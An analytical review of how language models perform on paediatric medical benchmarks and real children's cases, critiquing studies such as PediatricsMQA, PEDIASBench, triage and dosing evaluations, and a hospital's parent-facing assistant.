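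In *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ruled out the first of these explanations by starting every version from the same base model. They gave each version the same amount of training text and changed only its type. One version learned from textbook material and factual exam questions, and another from patient cases, including hospital records and exam questions that describe a patient. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model. The score for medicines is an F1 score, which measures how closely the model's list matched the drugs that patients received on leaving hospital.

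| | Before tuning | Textbook and exam facts | Patient cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, factual questions | 55.8 | 68.6 | 67.6 |
| MedQA | 50.4 | 56.3 | 56.4 |
| Main diagnosis, from records | 72.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 |
| Where the patient goes after discharge | 15.0 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| Medicines at discharge | 19.4 | 16.2 | 30.2 |

Textbook training raised the score by 12.8 points on MedMCQA, which had supplied some of the training questions, but by only 5.9 on MedQA, a different exam. The score for finding the main diagnosis from hospital records rose by 4 points, and the score for choosing medicines fell by 3.2. By the formula at the start of this section, almost 9 of the 12.8 points did not carry over to diagnosis from records, and none carried over to choosing medicines. But the model also got 11 points better at predicting where patients would go after discharge, so textbook training had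 some benefit for practical tasks.

The same textbook training had a different effect on Llama 3.1, the other base model. It slightly lowered the model's MedQA score and raised its score on medicines by 3.6 points. All the scores for diagnosis and discharge are whole percentages, so each of those tasks may have had only about 100 cases, and differences of a few points could be due to chance.

The patient-case versions did best, but they had been trained on similar tasks from the same hospital database that supplied the test. Their success therefore shows that a model improves at the tasks it is trained on, and the improvement may be smaller at another hospital. Fan and colleagues provide a fairer test of the textbook versions, which had not been trained on those records.

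Nobody appears to have tried the same experiment in paediatrics, fine-tuning a model on questions like those in PediatricsMQA and comparing its performance on a children's hospital's records before and after. Bahaj and colleagues' warning that such tuning could make models less effective with real children is therefore still a prediction, though a plausible one.

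## What paediatric benchmarks measure

Most questions in standard medical benchmarks concern adults, so the benchmarks reveal little about how a model handles children's medicine. In *What About the Children?*, Bahaj, Chetouani and Ghogho (2025) set out to measure this imbalance and its effect on models' scores. They also assembled PediatricsQA, a set of paediatric questions, which Bahaj and colleagues later expanded into PediatricsMQA.

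The imbalance begins in medical research, from which models learn much of their medicine. Bahaj and colleagues cite a study of conditions in which children carry nearly 60% of the disease burden. Only about 12% of the drug trials for those conditions focused on children.

The standard benchmarks contain many paediatric questions. *Are LLMs Ready for Pediatrics?* found 1,653 in MedQA, about twice as many as the 831 in PediatricsQA. If that count is from the English version of MedQA, which has about 12,700 questions, at least 13% of them concern children.

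A single overall score hides how a model did on paediatric questions. In *Closing the Pediatric Divide*, GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, answered 71.0% of MedQA's adult questions correctly but only 55.4% of its paediatric ones. If 13% of the questions are about children, that 15.6-point gap lowers the overall score by only about two points, so it is easy to miss without a separate paediatric score.

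### How Bahaj and colleagues built PediatricsMQA

PediatricsMQA has 3,417 text questions and 2,067 questions about images. Each question has four to six options and one right answer. The questions cover seven stages of development, from before birth to adolescence.

For the text questions, Bahaj and colleagues started with PediatricsQA and added material from textbooks, question banks and medical exams. To avoid copyright problems, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to reword the questions and options, and they changed the order of the options. They then checked the results by hand and removed questions that had obvious answers or depended on missing context.

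The image questions use 634 images from three sources:

- **Skin lesions.** Bahaj and colleagues took photographs of patients under 18 from an existing collection and filled in question templates with the recorded diagnosis or the lesion's place on the body.
- **Eyes.** They gave Gemini images from another collection, along with the doctors' notes, and had it write five questions about each.
- **Case reports.** They gave Gemini images from the journal *Case Reports in Pediatrics*, with the captions and surrounding text. Gemini again wrote five questions and answers for each, with instructions to make them as challenging as possible.

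Many of the questions Gemini wrote about the case reports were unusable because nobody could answer them without reading the caption. Human labellers removed these, along with questions whose answers Gemini had generated without drawing on the article. Bahaj and colleagues do not say whether the labellers were doctors.

As with other exam-style questions, a model can answer these by recognising the right option, without taking a history. The case reports are also skewed towards rare conditions, because journals seldom publish reports of common ones such as ordinary ear infections.

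Bahaj and colleagues told the models to reply with a single letter and no reasoning. This makes marking easy, but it may understate what a model can do when a doctor lets it work through a problem. The researchers plan to add questions that need several steps of reasoning.

### Are the questions harder because they concern children?

All seven models that Bahaj and colleagues tested on text scored lower on PediatricsMQA than on two general benchmarks made from medical exams:

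| | PediatricsMQA | MedMCQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.8% | 74.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70.6% | 70.8% | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.1% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.9% | 61.6% | 59.3% |
| Llama-Medx | 50.4% | 60.5% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 38.5% | 43.2% | 44.9% |
| MedAlpaca | 31.1% | 37.5% | 41.7% |

The gap between a language model's scores on PediatricsMQA and on a general medical benchmark depends heavily on which general benchmark is used. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 8.4 points lower on PediatricsMQA than on MedQA, but only 0.2 points lower than on MedMCQA. Its scores on the two general benchmarks differed by 8.2 points, which the patients' ages can hardly explain. The gap has been taken as a sign that paediatrics is especially difficult for language models, but PediatricsMQA may simply be one of the harder exams.

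MedAlpaca and Llama-Medx, the two models tuned for medicine, have the largest gaps. Bahaj and colleagues copied these models' scores on the general benchmarks from results published by others, who may have used different instructions. Any such difference could account for part of the gaps.

*Are LLMs Ready for Pediatrics?* made a fairer comparison, using MedQA to test eight models on adult and paediatric questions from the same exam. Five of them, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, did significantly worse on the paediatric questions, some by more than 10 percentage points. The other three did about equally well on both. GPT-4o, for example, scored 83.6% on the adult questions and 83.2% on the paediatric ones.

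Larger models seem to have less of this weakness. *Closing the Pediatric Divide* compared three sizes of GPT-5 on 1,000 adult and 1,000 paediatric questions from MedQA:

| | Adult | Paediatric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 71.0% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 81.5% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 | 86.3% | 88.5% |

The full model's small advantage on children's questions was not statistically significant. If the paediatric questions were inherently harder, the full model should have scored lower on them too. A likely explanation is that smaller models retain less of the rare material in their training data, and paediatrics is rarer than adult medicine. But MedQA has been public for years, and a large model can memorise more of its questions, which would close the gap without any better understanding of paediatrics.

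#### Allowing for guesses

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.0% on PediatricsMQA's image questions, compared with 68.3% to 80.8% on three older image benchmarks. These scores are hard to compare because Bahaj and colleagues used only the "closed" questions from the older benchmarks, most of which need just a yes or a no. A model guessing at random would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, but only about 25% on questions with four options.

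A standard correction rescales each score so that blind guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100%. If *s* is the score and *g* is the score from guessing, then

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{s-g}{1-g}.$$

For Gemini 2.0 Flash and HuatuoGPT-Vision, a smaller medical model, the correction gives roughly these results:

| | PediatricsMQA images | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
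| Gemini, original score | 55% | 68% | 81% | 75% |
| Gemini, corrected | 40% | 37% | 62% | 51% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, original score | 57% | 64% | 76% | 58% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, corrected | 42% | 27% | 52% | 16% |

After correction, both models did better on the children's images than on VQA-RAD, and HuatuoGPT-Vision also did better on them than on PathVQA. The figures are approximate because some of the older questions have more than two answer options. Still, much of the apparent difficulty of the children's images comes from the number of options.

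### The claim about younger children

In their abstract, Bahaj and colleagues report "dramatic performance drops in younger cohorts". Their detailed results do not support such a strong claim. The table shows the two best models for each type of question:

| | Gemini 2.0 Flash, text | Llama 4 Maverick, text | Gemini 2.0 Flash, images | HuatuoGPT-Vision, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before birth | 73.8% | 77.2% | 56.6% | 59.6% |
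| Newborn (under 4 weeks) | 65.1% | 68.5% | 68.2% | 73.8% |
| Infant (1 month to 1 year) | 69.9% | 70.0% | 61.3% | 68.1% |
| Toddler (1–3 years) | 70.7% | 66.2% | 57.8% | 73.5% |
| Preschool (3–5) | 70.9% | 70.9% | 54.0% | 54.7% |
| School age (6–12) | 70.7% | 75.0% | 58.4% | 61.8% |
| Adolescent (13–18) | 74.7% | 78.0% | 47.2% | 54.0% |

On image questions, by contrast, both models scored about 20 points higher for newborns than for adolescents. Bahaj and colleagues write in the body of the paper that models typically scored higher on image questions for newborns and infants, and that most models showed no clear age trend on text questions.

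Six of the seven models did worse on text questions about newborns than on those about adolescents, by 3 to 10 points. If the text questions were spread evenly across age groups, each group would have about 490, and the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 3 points. The gaps of nearly 10 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick are therefore probably not due to chance. But questions about newborns may also be harder for people. Without paediatricians' scores on the same questions, nobody can tell whether the models have a particular problem with newborns.

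The source of the images could explain the opposite pattern there. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 40.7% on photographs of the back of the eye, well below its average. If most of those photographs show older children, they would lower the scores for older age groups even if age didn't make the images harder to read.

### Topics that may rest on one question

Bahaj and colleagues also compared models by topic. They name pharmacology, lipid disorders and neuroradiology as persistent weaknesses, and suggest that these subjects involve dense biochemistry, complex drug behaviour or reading scans.

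A simpler explanation is that four of the topics probably contain only one question each. On pharmacology, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout scored 100%, and the other five models scored 0%. On lipid disorders, Llama 4 Maverick scored 100% and the other six scored 0%. The scores on neuroradiology and genetic syndromes were also all either 0% or 100%. If each topic had even a few questions, at least one of the 28 scores would almost certainly have fallen somewhere in between.

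If so, the finding that models struggle with pharmacology is based on one question, which five of seven models got wrong. Other topics may include questions about drugs, but this is still a poor basis for judging a tool that doctors consult mostly about treatment.

Some of the larger topics give better evidence. The models' scores on vascular access (getting a tube or needle into a blood vessel) are consistent with a set of 16 questions, and the best score among the six models with published figures was six out of 16. Scores were also low on intussusception, an emergency in which one part of a young child's bowel slides into another. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 37.5% of those questions right and Llama 4 Scout 12.5%. These low scores could be due to gaps in the models' knowledge, badly worded questions or errors in the answer key.

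Bahaj and colleagues did not calculate error bars because, they suggested, a model would give similar results if they ran it again. That may be true, but rerunning a model doesn't address the uncertainty that comes from testing it on a limited number of questions. Getting the same answer to one pharmacology question a hundred times would not show how well a model knows pharmacology.

### Gemini as both question writer and test subject

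Gemini 2.0 Flash reworded the text questions, wrote many of the image questions, and was then one of the models tested on them. This could give it an unfair advantage. For example, it might answer questions in its own phrasing more accurately, or repeat a mistake it made when writing the answer key and be marked correct.

The results show little sign that Gemini had such an advantage. It trailed Llama 4 Maverick by 0.8 points on MedQA, 3.8 on MedMCQA and 2.2 on PediatricsMQA's text questions, so its relative position barely changed. On image questions, it beat HuatuoGPT-Vision on all three older benchmarks but narrowly lost to it on PediatricsMQA. Gemini had written the case-report questions with access to the article, so some may depend on details that are hard to see in the image.

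HuatuoGPT-Vision may have had its own advantage, because its developers trained it on images and captions from openly available medical articles, and *Case Reports in Pediatrics* is an open journal. If the journal's articles were in the training data, the model was trained on some of the test images together with the text that contained the answers.

### PEDIASBench

Zhu, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Function as Qualified Pediatricians?*, tried to test more of a paediatrician's job. Their benchmark, PEDIASBench, covers 19 subspecialties and 211 diseases. At least two experienced paediatricians reviewed every item, a stronger check than Bahaj and colleagues describe. Zhu and colleagues tested 12 models:

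| Part of the test | Source of the questions | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | Exams for four grades of doctor | Qwen3-235B: over 90% at the lowest grade, 88.75% at the highest |
| Several right answers | The same exams | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 44% |
| Cases in two stages | More than 200 real patients | DeepSeek-R1: 0.58 out of 1 |
| Ethics and safety | Questions that GPT-4o wrote from textbooks and regulations | Qwen2.5-72B: 92.05% |

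Zhu and colleagues conclude that models do well on basic knowledge but poorly on complex reasoning and changing cases. The scoring accounts for some of the difference between the benchmark's parts.

#### Questions with several right answers

A model gets credit for a question with several right answers only if it selects all of them and nothing else. Suppose a question has five options, and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole question right is

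$$0.85^5 \approx 0.44.$$

A model could therefore score 44% while being right about most of the options. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.87 on F1, which gives partial credit, so its wrong answers usually contained much of the right one. The missing part can still matter in a clinic, for instance if a model lists only four of the five tests a sick baby needs. But the fall from about 90% to 44% does not show that the models' knowledge is only half as good when questions get more complex.

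The results for individual subspecialties have the same problem as those for topics in PediatricsMQA. At the intermediate grade, the 12 models averaged 0% on cancer surgery and 4.17% on heart disease, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a limited capacity for deep clinical reasoning. However, the heart disease average may rest on only two questions, since 12 models that answered two questions each and got one right between them would score one in 24, or 4.17%.

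#### How the cases work

PEDIASBench includes real cases that GPT-4o divided into two stages. In the first, the model being tested sees the child's symptoms, history and examination findings, and answers a question about the likely diagnosis or the next tests. In the second, it gets new information, such as test results, and answers a question about the final diagnosis or treatment.

This two-stage format is closer to practice than an exam question, but the model's first answer has no effect on what happens next. If the model fails to suggest a lumbar puncture for a baby with possible meningitis, it may still receive the result in the second stage, even though in a real clinic nobody would have done the test. The cases therefore measure how well a model interprets information at two points in time, not whether it can manage a patient between them.

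Zhu and colleagues scored each answer with the formula

$$\text{score} = 0.7 \times \text{share of key points covered} + 0.3 \times \text{BERTScore}.$$

Key points are the essential elements of a good answer, such as a particular test or drug. BERTScore uses a language model to estimate how similar in meaning an answer is to the reference answer. Zhu and colleagues write that BERTScore's only role is to help match key points that a model has expressed in different words, but it also counts for 30% of the marks in their formula.

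The formula rewards what an answer includes and has no specific penalty for dangerous additions. Take an invented case of a feverish three-week-old with four key points: a blood culture, a urine test, a lumbar puncture and antibiotics through a drip. One answer includes all four but gives ten times the correct antibiotic dose. Another gives the right dose but forgets the urine test. If both have a BERTScore of 0.8, they score as follows:

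| | Key points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All four points, with a tenfold overdose | 4 of 4 | 0.94 |
| Right dose, urine test missing | 3 of 4 | 0.77 |

The second answer is incomplete, but the first could seriously harm the child. The formula also gives every key point equal weight, so omitting the urine test lowers the score as much as omitting the antibiotics.

If DeepSeek-R1's answers had an average BERTScore between 0.6 and 0.9, its score of 0.58 means that they covered between 44% and 57% of the key points, not that it solved 58% of the cases. This may understate its knowledge, because Zhu and colleagues told the models to answer "briefly" and then marked them on completeness. GPT-5 Mini came second on the questions with several right answers but scored only 0.48 on the cases, the lowest overall result they report for any model. Short answers may be part of the reason.

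Zhu and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning modes so that all 12 worked under similar conditions. This makes the comparison fairer but less useful to a hospital, which would normally leave reasoning on. Zhu and colleagues do not explain how they switched it off in DeepSeek-R1, a model designed to reason before it answers.

The paper also suggests that different models may suit different diseases. For example, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.92 on acid reflux, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.90 on a sunken chest. But the case section has 424 questions for 211 diseases, and about two questions per disease are weak grounds for choosing a model for any one of them.

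#### No doctors for comparison

The title of the study asks whether language models can function as qualified paediatricians, but no paediatricians took the test. The experiment therefore cannot support Zhu and colleagues' claim that the leading models "performed comparably to junior physicians". Scores of 44% on the questions with several right answers and 0.58 on the cases might be poor for a specialist, or they might be typical.

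A model can get a high ethics score by picking the correct options about consent and communication, but may still fail to follow those rules when a frightened parent argues with it. *PediatricAnxietyBench* (2025) addresses that situation more directly by testing whether a model's answers remain safe on real questions from an online medical service and on invented ones that put pressure on the model.

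### PediaBench

*PediaBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is older and larger, with 5,749 questions in Chinese from licensing exams, university finals and clinical guidelines. It includes multiple-choice questions, true-or-false statements, matching exercises, short written answers and 67 case analyses. This variety makes it harder for a model to do well just by picking up clues from the options.

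Unusually, the scoring weights true-or-false and multiple-choice questions by the share of tested models that got them wrong. A question counts for half a mark if fewer than 20% of the models got it wrong, and for two marks if at least 80% did.

This weighting gives extra credit for hard questions, but it also magnifies mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, most good models will be marked wrong, so the question will probably receive the highest weight. The weights also depend on which models Zhang and colleagues tested. Recalculating them with a stronger group of models would change an old model's score even if its answers stayed the same.

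GPT-4o marked the written answers. Zhang and colleagues compared its marks with human marks for four models' case analyses. Both ranked the models in the same order, but the marks could differ considerably. Human markers gave one model 296 marks, while GPT-4o gave it 231.

Of the 20 models in the main results, Qwen-MAX scored highest, with 75.74 out of 100. GPT-4o scored nearly 80, but Zhang and colleagues left it out of the ranking because it had also done the marking. Two models tuned for medicine scored zero on every true-or-false, multiple-choice and matching question because they did not follow the instructions for answering, so those zeros don't measure their knowledge of paediatrics. GPT-3.5's score of 46.38 may be partly due to weak Chinese.

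### Scores for newer models

Most of the models in these three benchmark papers date from 2024 and 2025, and a few are older. Few, if any, 2026 models have published scores on the same benchmarks, so the percentages above may not reflect the performance of the models doctors use now.

Results on other paediatric exams suggest that the strongest models were already close to the maximum score in 2025. *Performance of DeepSeek and GPT Models on Pediatric Board Preparation Questions* tested models on 266 practice questions for the American specialist exam. GPT-4 answered 82.7% correctly, the later GPT-4.5 answered 96.6%, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 98.1%. DeepSeek-R1's five mistakes mainly involved metabolic disorders and rare genetic syndromes.

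DeepSeek-R1 also scored 0.58 on the PEDIASBench cases. The two figures use different scales, so they do not contradict each other, but a vendor could accurately quote the first and a critic the second. A paediatric score means little without the questions and marking scheme used to produce it.

A large model's near-perfect score doesn't show how well the smaller models that a hospital can run on its own computers perform. *Assessing the capability of large language models in answering pediatric critical care* (Chanci, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested open-source models of various sizes, especially the smaller, more efficient ones, on exam-style questions about critically ill children.

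OpenEvidence's Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA in September 2026, so it must have answered all of the exam's paediatric questions correctly. On that exam at least, the best models no longer show a gap between adult and paediatric questions. Paediatric exam questions can still reveal weaknesses in smaller models, but they are becoming less useful for comparing the best ones.

### Training on questions like these

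Bahaj and colleagues suggest using the process behind PediatricsMQA to make a larger set of questions, then training a specialist paediatric model on those questions. It is unclear whether any developer has done so.

*Large language models performance on pediatrics question* (2024) had already recommended building customised systems by training open-source models on dedicated paediatric datasets. The researchers expected this to make children's healthcare more accurate and accessible.

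If training with Bahaj and colleagues' method raised a model's score on PediatricsMQA, the gain would be hard to interpret, because the training questions would come from the same kinds of books and journals as the test questions, and Gemini would have worded both. The model could improve by learning more paediatrics, by seeing the test's source material during training, or by getting used to how Gemini writes wrong options. To tell these explanations apart, the developer would also have to test the model on questions written by people from different sources.

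## How models perform on real children's cases

Exam questions about children usually supply the facts that are hardest to get in a clinic, such as the child's weight, a description of the pain and the abnormal findings. These facts are harder to establish with a child than with an adult.

Normal values change with age. A resting heart rate of 150 beats a minute is normal in a newborn but alarming in a 15-year-old. Small children also can't describe their symptoms. A two-year-old with appendicitis may just cry and refuse food. The doctor hears the history from a parent, who may already have decided the child is teething.

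Rare diseases in children often look like common infections at first. Leukaemia can begin with tiredness, fever and pale skin, and a family doctor sees tired, feverish children every week in winter. She may go years without seeing a new case of leukaemia, so she has little experience to help her judge whether a model is right to suggest it or leave it out.

Decisions about children also involve more people. Parents consent for a young child, an older child has a growing say, and a teenager may tell the doctor something that the parents don't know. Unlike an adult, a baby who is allergic to penicillin can't stop a wrong prescription by speaking up. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a legal analysis of AI misdiagnosis, gives this as one reason AI errors are especially worrying in paediatrics.

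### Doses that depend on weight

Many drugs have a standard adult dose, but a child's dose depends on weight, age and how far organs such as the kidneys have matured. Much paediatric prescribing is also off-label, meaning outside the uses regulators have approved, and doctors extrapolate these doses from research on adults. According to *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, medication errors are about as common in children as in adults but more likely to cause harm.

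Suppose a doctor wants to give 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram to an infant who weighs 8 kg:

| | Dose |
|---|---|
| Correct calculation (15 × 8) | 120 mg |
| 8 kg misread as 8 lb, or 3.6 kg | 54 mg |
| Decimal point in the wrong place | 1,200 mg |

The 54 mg dose is too weak to do much, and the 1,200 mg dose could damage the infant's liver. In an adult, a tenfold error would mean taking 20 tablets instead of two, which would be easy to notice. But 1,200 mg is close to an ordinary adult dose, so a doctor who mostly treats adults could easily miss the mistake. A model can also do the arithmetic correctly and still recommend 54 mg if the record has the wrong unit.

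In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) tested six free chatbots on much harder dosing problems. They asked for antibiotic doses for three invented patients with failing kidneys: a 25-year-old woman, an 11-year-old boy and a two-year-old girl who weighed 10 kg. Both children were on blood-filtering machines, which remove some of the drug along with the waste. Six investigators asked every chatbot the same questions, and the team compared the answers with doses it had agreed on from the literature.

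Agreement averaged 94% for OpenEvidence, 50% for ChatGPT and 28% for Google's Gemini. These figures combine the adult with the two children, so they don't show whether the chatbots did worse with children. When one investigator asked ChatGPT the same question three times, the highest daily dose it gave was on average nearly six times the lowest.

One answer about the two-year-old, from Anthropic's model Claude, shows that sound working can hide a dangerous mistake. Claude used reasonable equations to estimate how fast her body and the machine would clear meropenem, an antibiotic. It then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day, although the agreed range for a child of her weight was 800 to 1,200 mg. It also made an error converting this dose to an hourly rate, giving 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour, ten times too high. A nurse who followed the daily total would give the girl at most half of what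 she needed, while one who set the pump by the hourly rate would give 3,120 to 4,080 mg a day, roughly three to five times the agreed amount.

Chanci and colleagues also reported that models struggled with calculations, but their evidence is weak. On their 92 intensive care questions, Llama-3.3-70B scored 74% overall and the much smaller Phi-4 scored 73%, while two doctors training in the specialty scored 74% and 82%. On the calculation questions, Llama scored 50% and Phi-4 scored 25%, but one of the doctors also scored only 50%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only four questions.

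### Written cases from hospital records

*Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department* (Del Monte, Barolo and colleagues, 2025) compared five chatbots with 23 doctors on 80 cases from a children's hospital in Turin. Two paediatricians turned the records into short written cases in Italian, with the history, examination and vital signs but no laboratory results. Each chatbot and doctor gave a main diagnosis and two alternatives. A correct main diagnosis earned one point, and a correct alternative or an imprecise answer earned part of a point.

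| | Score out of 80 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.5 |
| Paediatric residents (average of 6) | 64.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.8 |
| Paediatric emergency physicians (average of 10) | 60.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.5 |
| Emergency medicine residents (average of 7) | 44.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.8 |

GPT-4o was completely wrong in only four cases. The emergency medicine residents, who train mainly with adults, had the most to gain from help. Del Monte and colleagues write that all the models outperformed them, but Llama-3-8B scored about ten points lower than the residents. Llama-3-8B was the only model the researchers ran on their own computers, a setup that a hospital might prefer for privacy.

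The effect of over-reliance depends on the model. Judging by these scores, uncritically trusting GPT-4o would probably improve an emergency medicine resident's performance, while trusting Llama-3-8B the same way would worsen it.

The test favoured the chatbots in some ways. The doctors could not look anything up or ask a colleague, as they would at work. The two paediatricians who wrote the cases also marked the answers. They presumably knew the final diagnoses, so they may have kept the most telling details. They left out injuries and cases in which tests had settled the diagnosis. Four of the 80 cases were cancers, a far higher share than in an ordinary emergency department.

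#### A combination that nobody tried

In March 2026, Cristian Launes and colleagues published a study from the Sant Joan de Déu hospital in Barcelona in the journal Pediatric Investigation. According to Contemporary Pediatrics' *AI tools enhance pediatric diagnostic accuracy* (2026), they compared four models with 78 clinicians on 50 real cases, half of them rare diseases. They also prepared versions of 20 cases with more clinical information, making 70 scenarios in total, and tested each model on every scenario three times.

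OpenAI's o1-preview ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 59%, compared with 48.2% for the clinicians. The advantage was largest for rare diseases, where o1-preview had six times the clinicians' odds of including the right diagnosis among its top five.

Which model looks better depends on the mix of cases. o1-preview did best on rare diseases, at 50%, and Claude did best on common ones, at 77.1%. If the 70 scenarios were split evenly between the two types, o1-preview got about 70% of the common ones right and Claude about 41% of the rare ones. The two models would then be almost equal overall in this study, but Claude would do better in a general clinic and o1-preview in a centre for rare diseases.

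The study's most quoted result is 94.3% for clinicians and AI together. This is the share of cases in which the right diagnosis appeared in the top five of either the clinicians or the model, according to the press release, AlphaGalileo's *Pediatric Investigation Study Finds AI and Clinicians Together Improve Pediatric Diagnosis*. The study did not test clinicians working with a model, although Contemporary Pediatrics presents the figure as the accuracy of AI "used in conjunction with human expertise".

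Adding another list can never lower such a count, so the combination had to do at least as well as the clinicians or the model alone. In the simple model's terms, the calculation assumes *a* = 1 and *w* = 0, meaning that the clinician accepts every right suggestion and no wrong ones. Real clinicians are much less accurate than that. The 94.3% is 66 of the 70 scenarios. Contemporary Pediatrics reports that this was 10% better than the clinicians alone, so the model probably supplied a missing diagnosis in six or seven scenarios. Another paediatrician's list might have supplied some of them too.

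### Which of two children is sicker?

The largest study of real children's records tested triage, the decision about who needs care first. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, used 228,104 visits to two children's hospitals in California. They paired children whom staff had assigned different urgency levels, then asked GPT-5-mini which child in each pair was sicker, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

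The model was right for 73% of pairs. It did best, at 96%, when one child needed immediate care and the other was not urgent. About half of the pairs involved two neighbouring levels in the middle of the scale, and it was right for only 65% of those.

The model's mistakes depended strongly on age. When it compared an infant with an adolescent, it was right 89% of the time if the infant was sicker and 52% of the time if the adolescent was, which is hardly better than guessing. It would therefore often have made a sicker adolescent wait behind a healthier infant.

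One possible explanation is that the model applied adult standards to babies' heart rates and so treated normal readings as dangerous, but Narang and colleagues did not test this. Some extra caution with babies is also sensible. But staff already tend to rate young children as too urgent and older ones as not urgent enough. The staff ratings used as the standard probably share this bias, and the model leaned even further towards young children, so its true bias may be larger than these figures suggest.

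GPT-5-mini predicted deaths and long intensive care stays at least as well as the staff's urgency levels. It was worse at predicting which child the hospital would admit (85% against 91%). The comparison slightly favours the model because it read notes doctors wrote after triage, when they may have known more than the triage nurse.

Narang and colleagues point out that GPT-5-mini did worse with children than an earlier model had done with adults. The adult result came from another study with different patients, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to age.

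### A language model that only reads the notes

Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, took the diagnosis away from the language model altogether. Their system for suspected appendicitis works in four steps:

1. Llama-3.1-8B reads a description of the child and extracts findings such as temperature, white blood cell count and the width of the appendix on ultrasound.
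2. Fixed rules delete impossible values, such as a temperature of 60 °C.
3. A separate statistical model, trained on 580 children from a hospital in Regensburg, calculates the risk of appendicitis.
4. The language model writes a summary for the doctor.

A doctor can check this system's answer more easily than a chatbot's, because she can compare the extracted findings with the notes. The system is also less sensitive to the order of the facts in the notes. When Bateni and Abdolali swapped the two halves of each description, the language models that diagnosed directly did markedly worse, while the hybrid's performance stayed fairly stable.

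They also tested it on 301 children from another German hospital, in Düsseldorf. The last row is a comparison that needs no AI:

| | Missed appendicitis (of 230) | False alarms (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid system | 15 | 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 57 | 31 |
| OpenAI o3-pro | 67 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 10 |
| Calling every case appendicitis | 0 | 71 |

Compared with GPT-5.5, the hybrid missed 63 fewer cases and raised 33 more false alarms, a trade-off most surgeons would accept. But diagnosing appendicitis in every child would avoid the hybrid's remaining 15 misses and add 28 false alarms. If missing appendicitis is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm, that rule is better than the hybrid for this group, because three-quarters of these children had appendicitis. The rule would be useless for the many children with stomach ache whom a family doctor sees, and nobody has tested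 the hybrid on such children.

The comparison with the language models is also uneven. The statistical model was trained on data from hundreds of similar patients, so some of its advantage may come from that training rather than from dividing the work. Its listed inputs also include the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives. Children who have an operation tend to stay longer, so this input could reveal the answer.

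The researchers also appear to have mixed up two sets of results. They say the final system uses a method called XGBoost, but its Düsseldorf figures exactly match those they report for another method, LightGBM. XGBoost, working directly from the hospital's data, missed 19 cases and raised 38 false alarms, so the correct figures are probably not very different.

Finally, the researchers generated the notes from tables of real patients' data and had Llama reword them, so no doctor wrote them. Real notes contain abbreviations, contradictions and gaps, which would make it harder for the language model to extract the findings, its only diagnostic task.

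### When a parent asks

Parents can now consult a model without a doctor. *Real-World Use and Expert-Guided Optimization of a Large Language Model* (Wei, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines Xiaoyi, a free assistant that a children's hospital in Chongqing helped to develop. Between April and December 2025, the caregivers of 8,266 children started 16,074 conversations with it, most often about symptoms such as fever and cough. Nearly 44% of the conversations took place outside clinic hours.

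Forty of the hospital's paediatricians rated 1,000 conversations from the first three months. The team then revised Xiaoyi's instructions, expanded its reference material and added rules to check its answers. The paediatricians rated another 1,000 conversations from the following months:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 61.4% | 87.4% |
| Good overall quality | 65.2% | 74.3% |
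| Severely inappropriate | 2.8% | 0.9% |

Before the changes, Xiaoyi had recommended ibuprofen for a baby under six months and an antihistamine for an 18-month-old. The paediatricians found no such drug errors afterwards. The most common remaining faults involved age, such as feeding amounts that did not suit the baby. Xiaoyi also sometimes asked questions suited only to older children, such as questions about stomach pain, which a one-year-old cannot report.

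This is encouraging evidence that tuning can carry over to new cases, because the second sample came from conversations after the changes. But the paediatricians whose criticisms guided the changes also judged the results, and they were not blinded to which version they were rating. Some of their criteria also reflected local preferences. They marked Xiaoyi down for sending a family to "paediatrics" without naming a subspecialty, but naming one makes sense in a large children's hospital and not in a town with one paediatrician. Part of the improvement could therefore be mild overfitting to the panel.

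Parents started about 60 conversations a day, so at a rate of 0.9%, roughly one conversation every two days was severely inappropriate. Wei and colleagues did not follow up the children, so nobody knows whether any were harmed.

#### Pressure from worried parents

*Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (Zolfaghari, 2026) used PediatricAnxietyBench to test whether anxious parents could push models into unsafe answers. In the benchmark's invented questions, parents insist on a definite diagnosis or say they can't afford a doctor. Zolfaghari told three older open models not to diagnose or prescribe, to express uncertainty and to send emergencies to hospital, then asked each model all 300 questions.

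The pressure did not lower the models' safety scores, and it raised Mistral-7B's by about one point out of 15. This is weak evidence that the models stay safe under pressure, because the analysis counted only 30 of the benchmark's 150 pressured questions as pressured. Each model also replied only once, so the test did not cover parents who keep arguing after a cautious answer.

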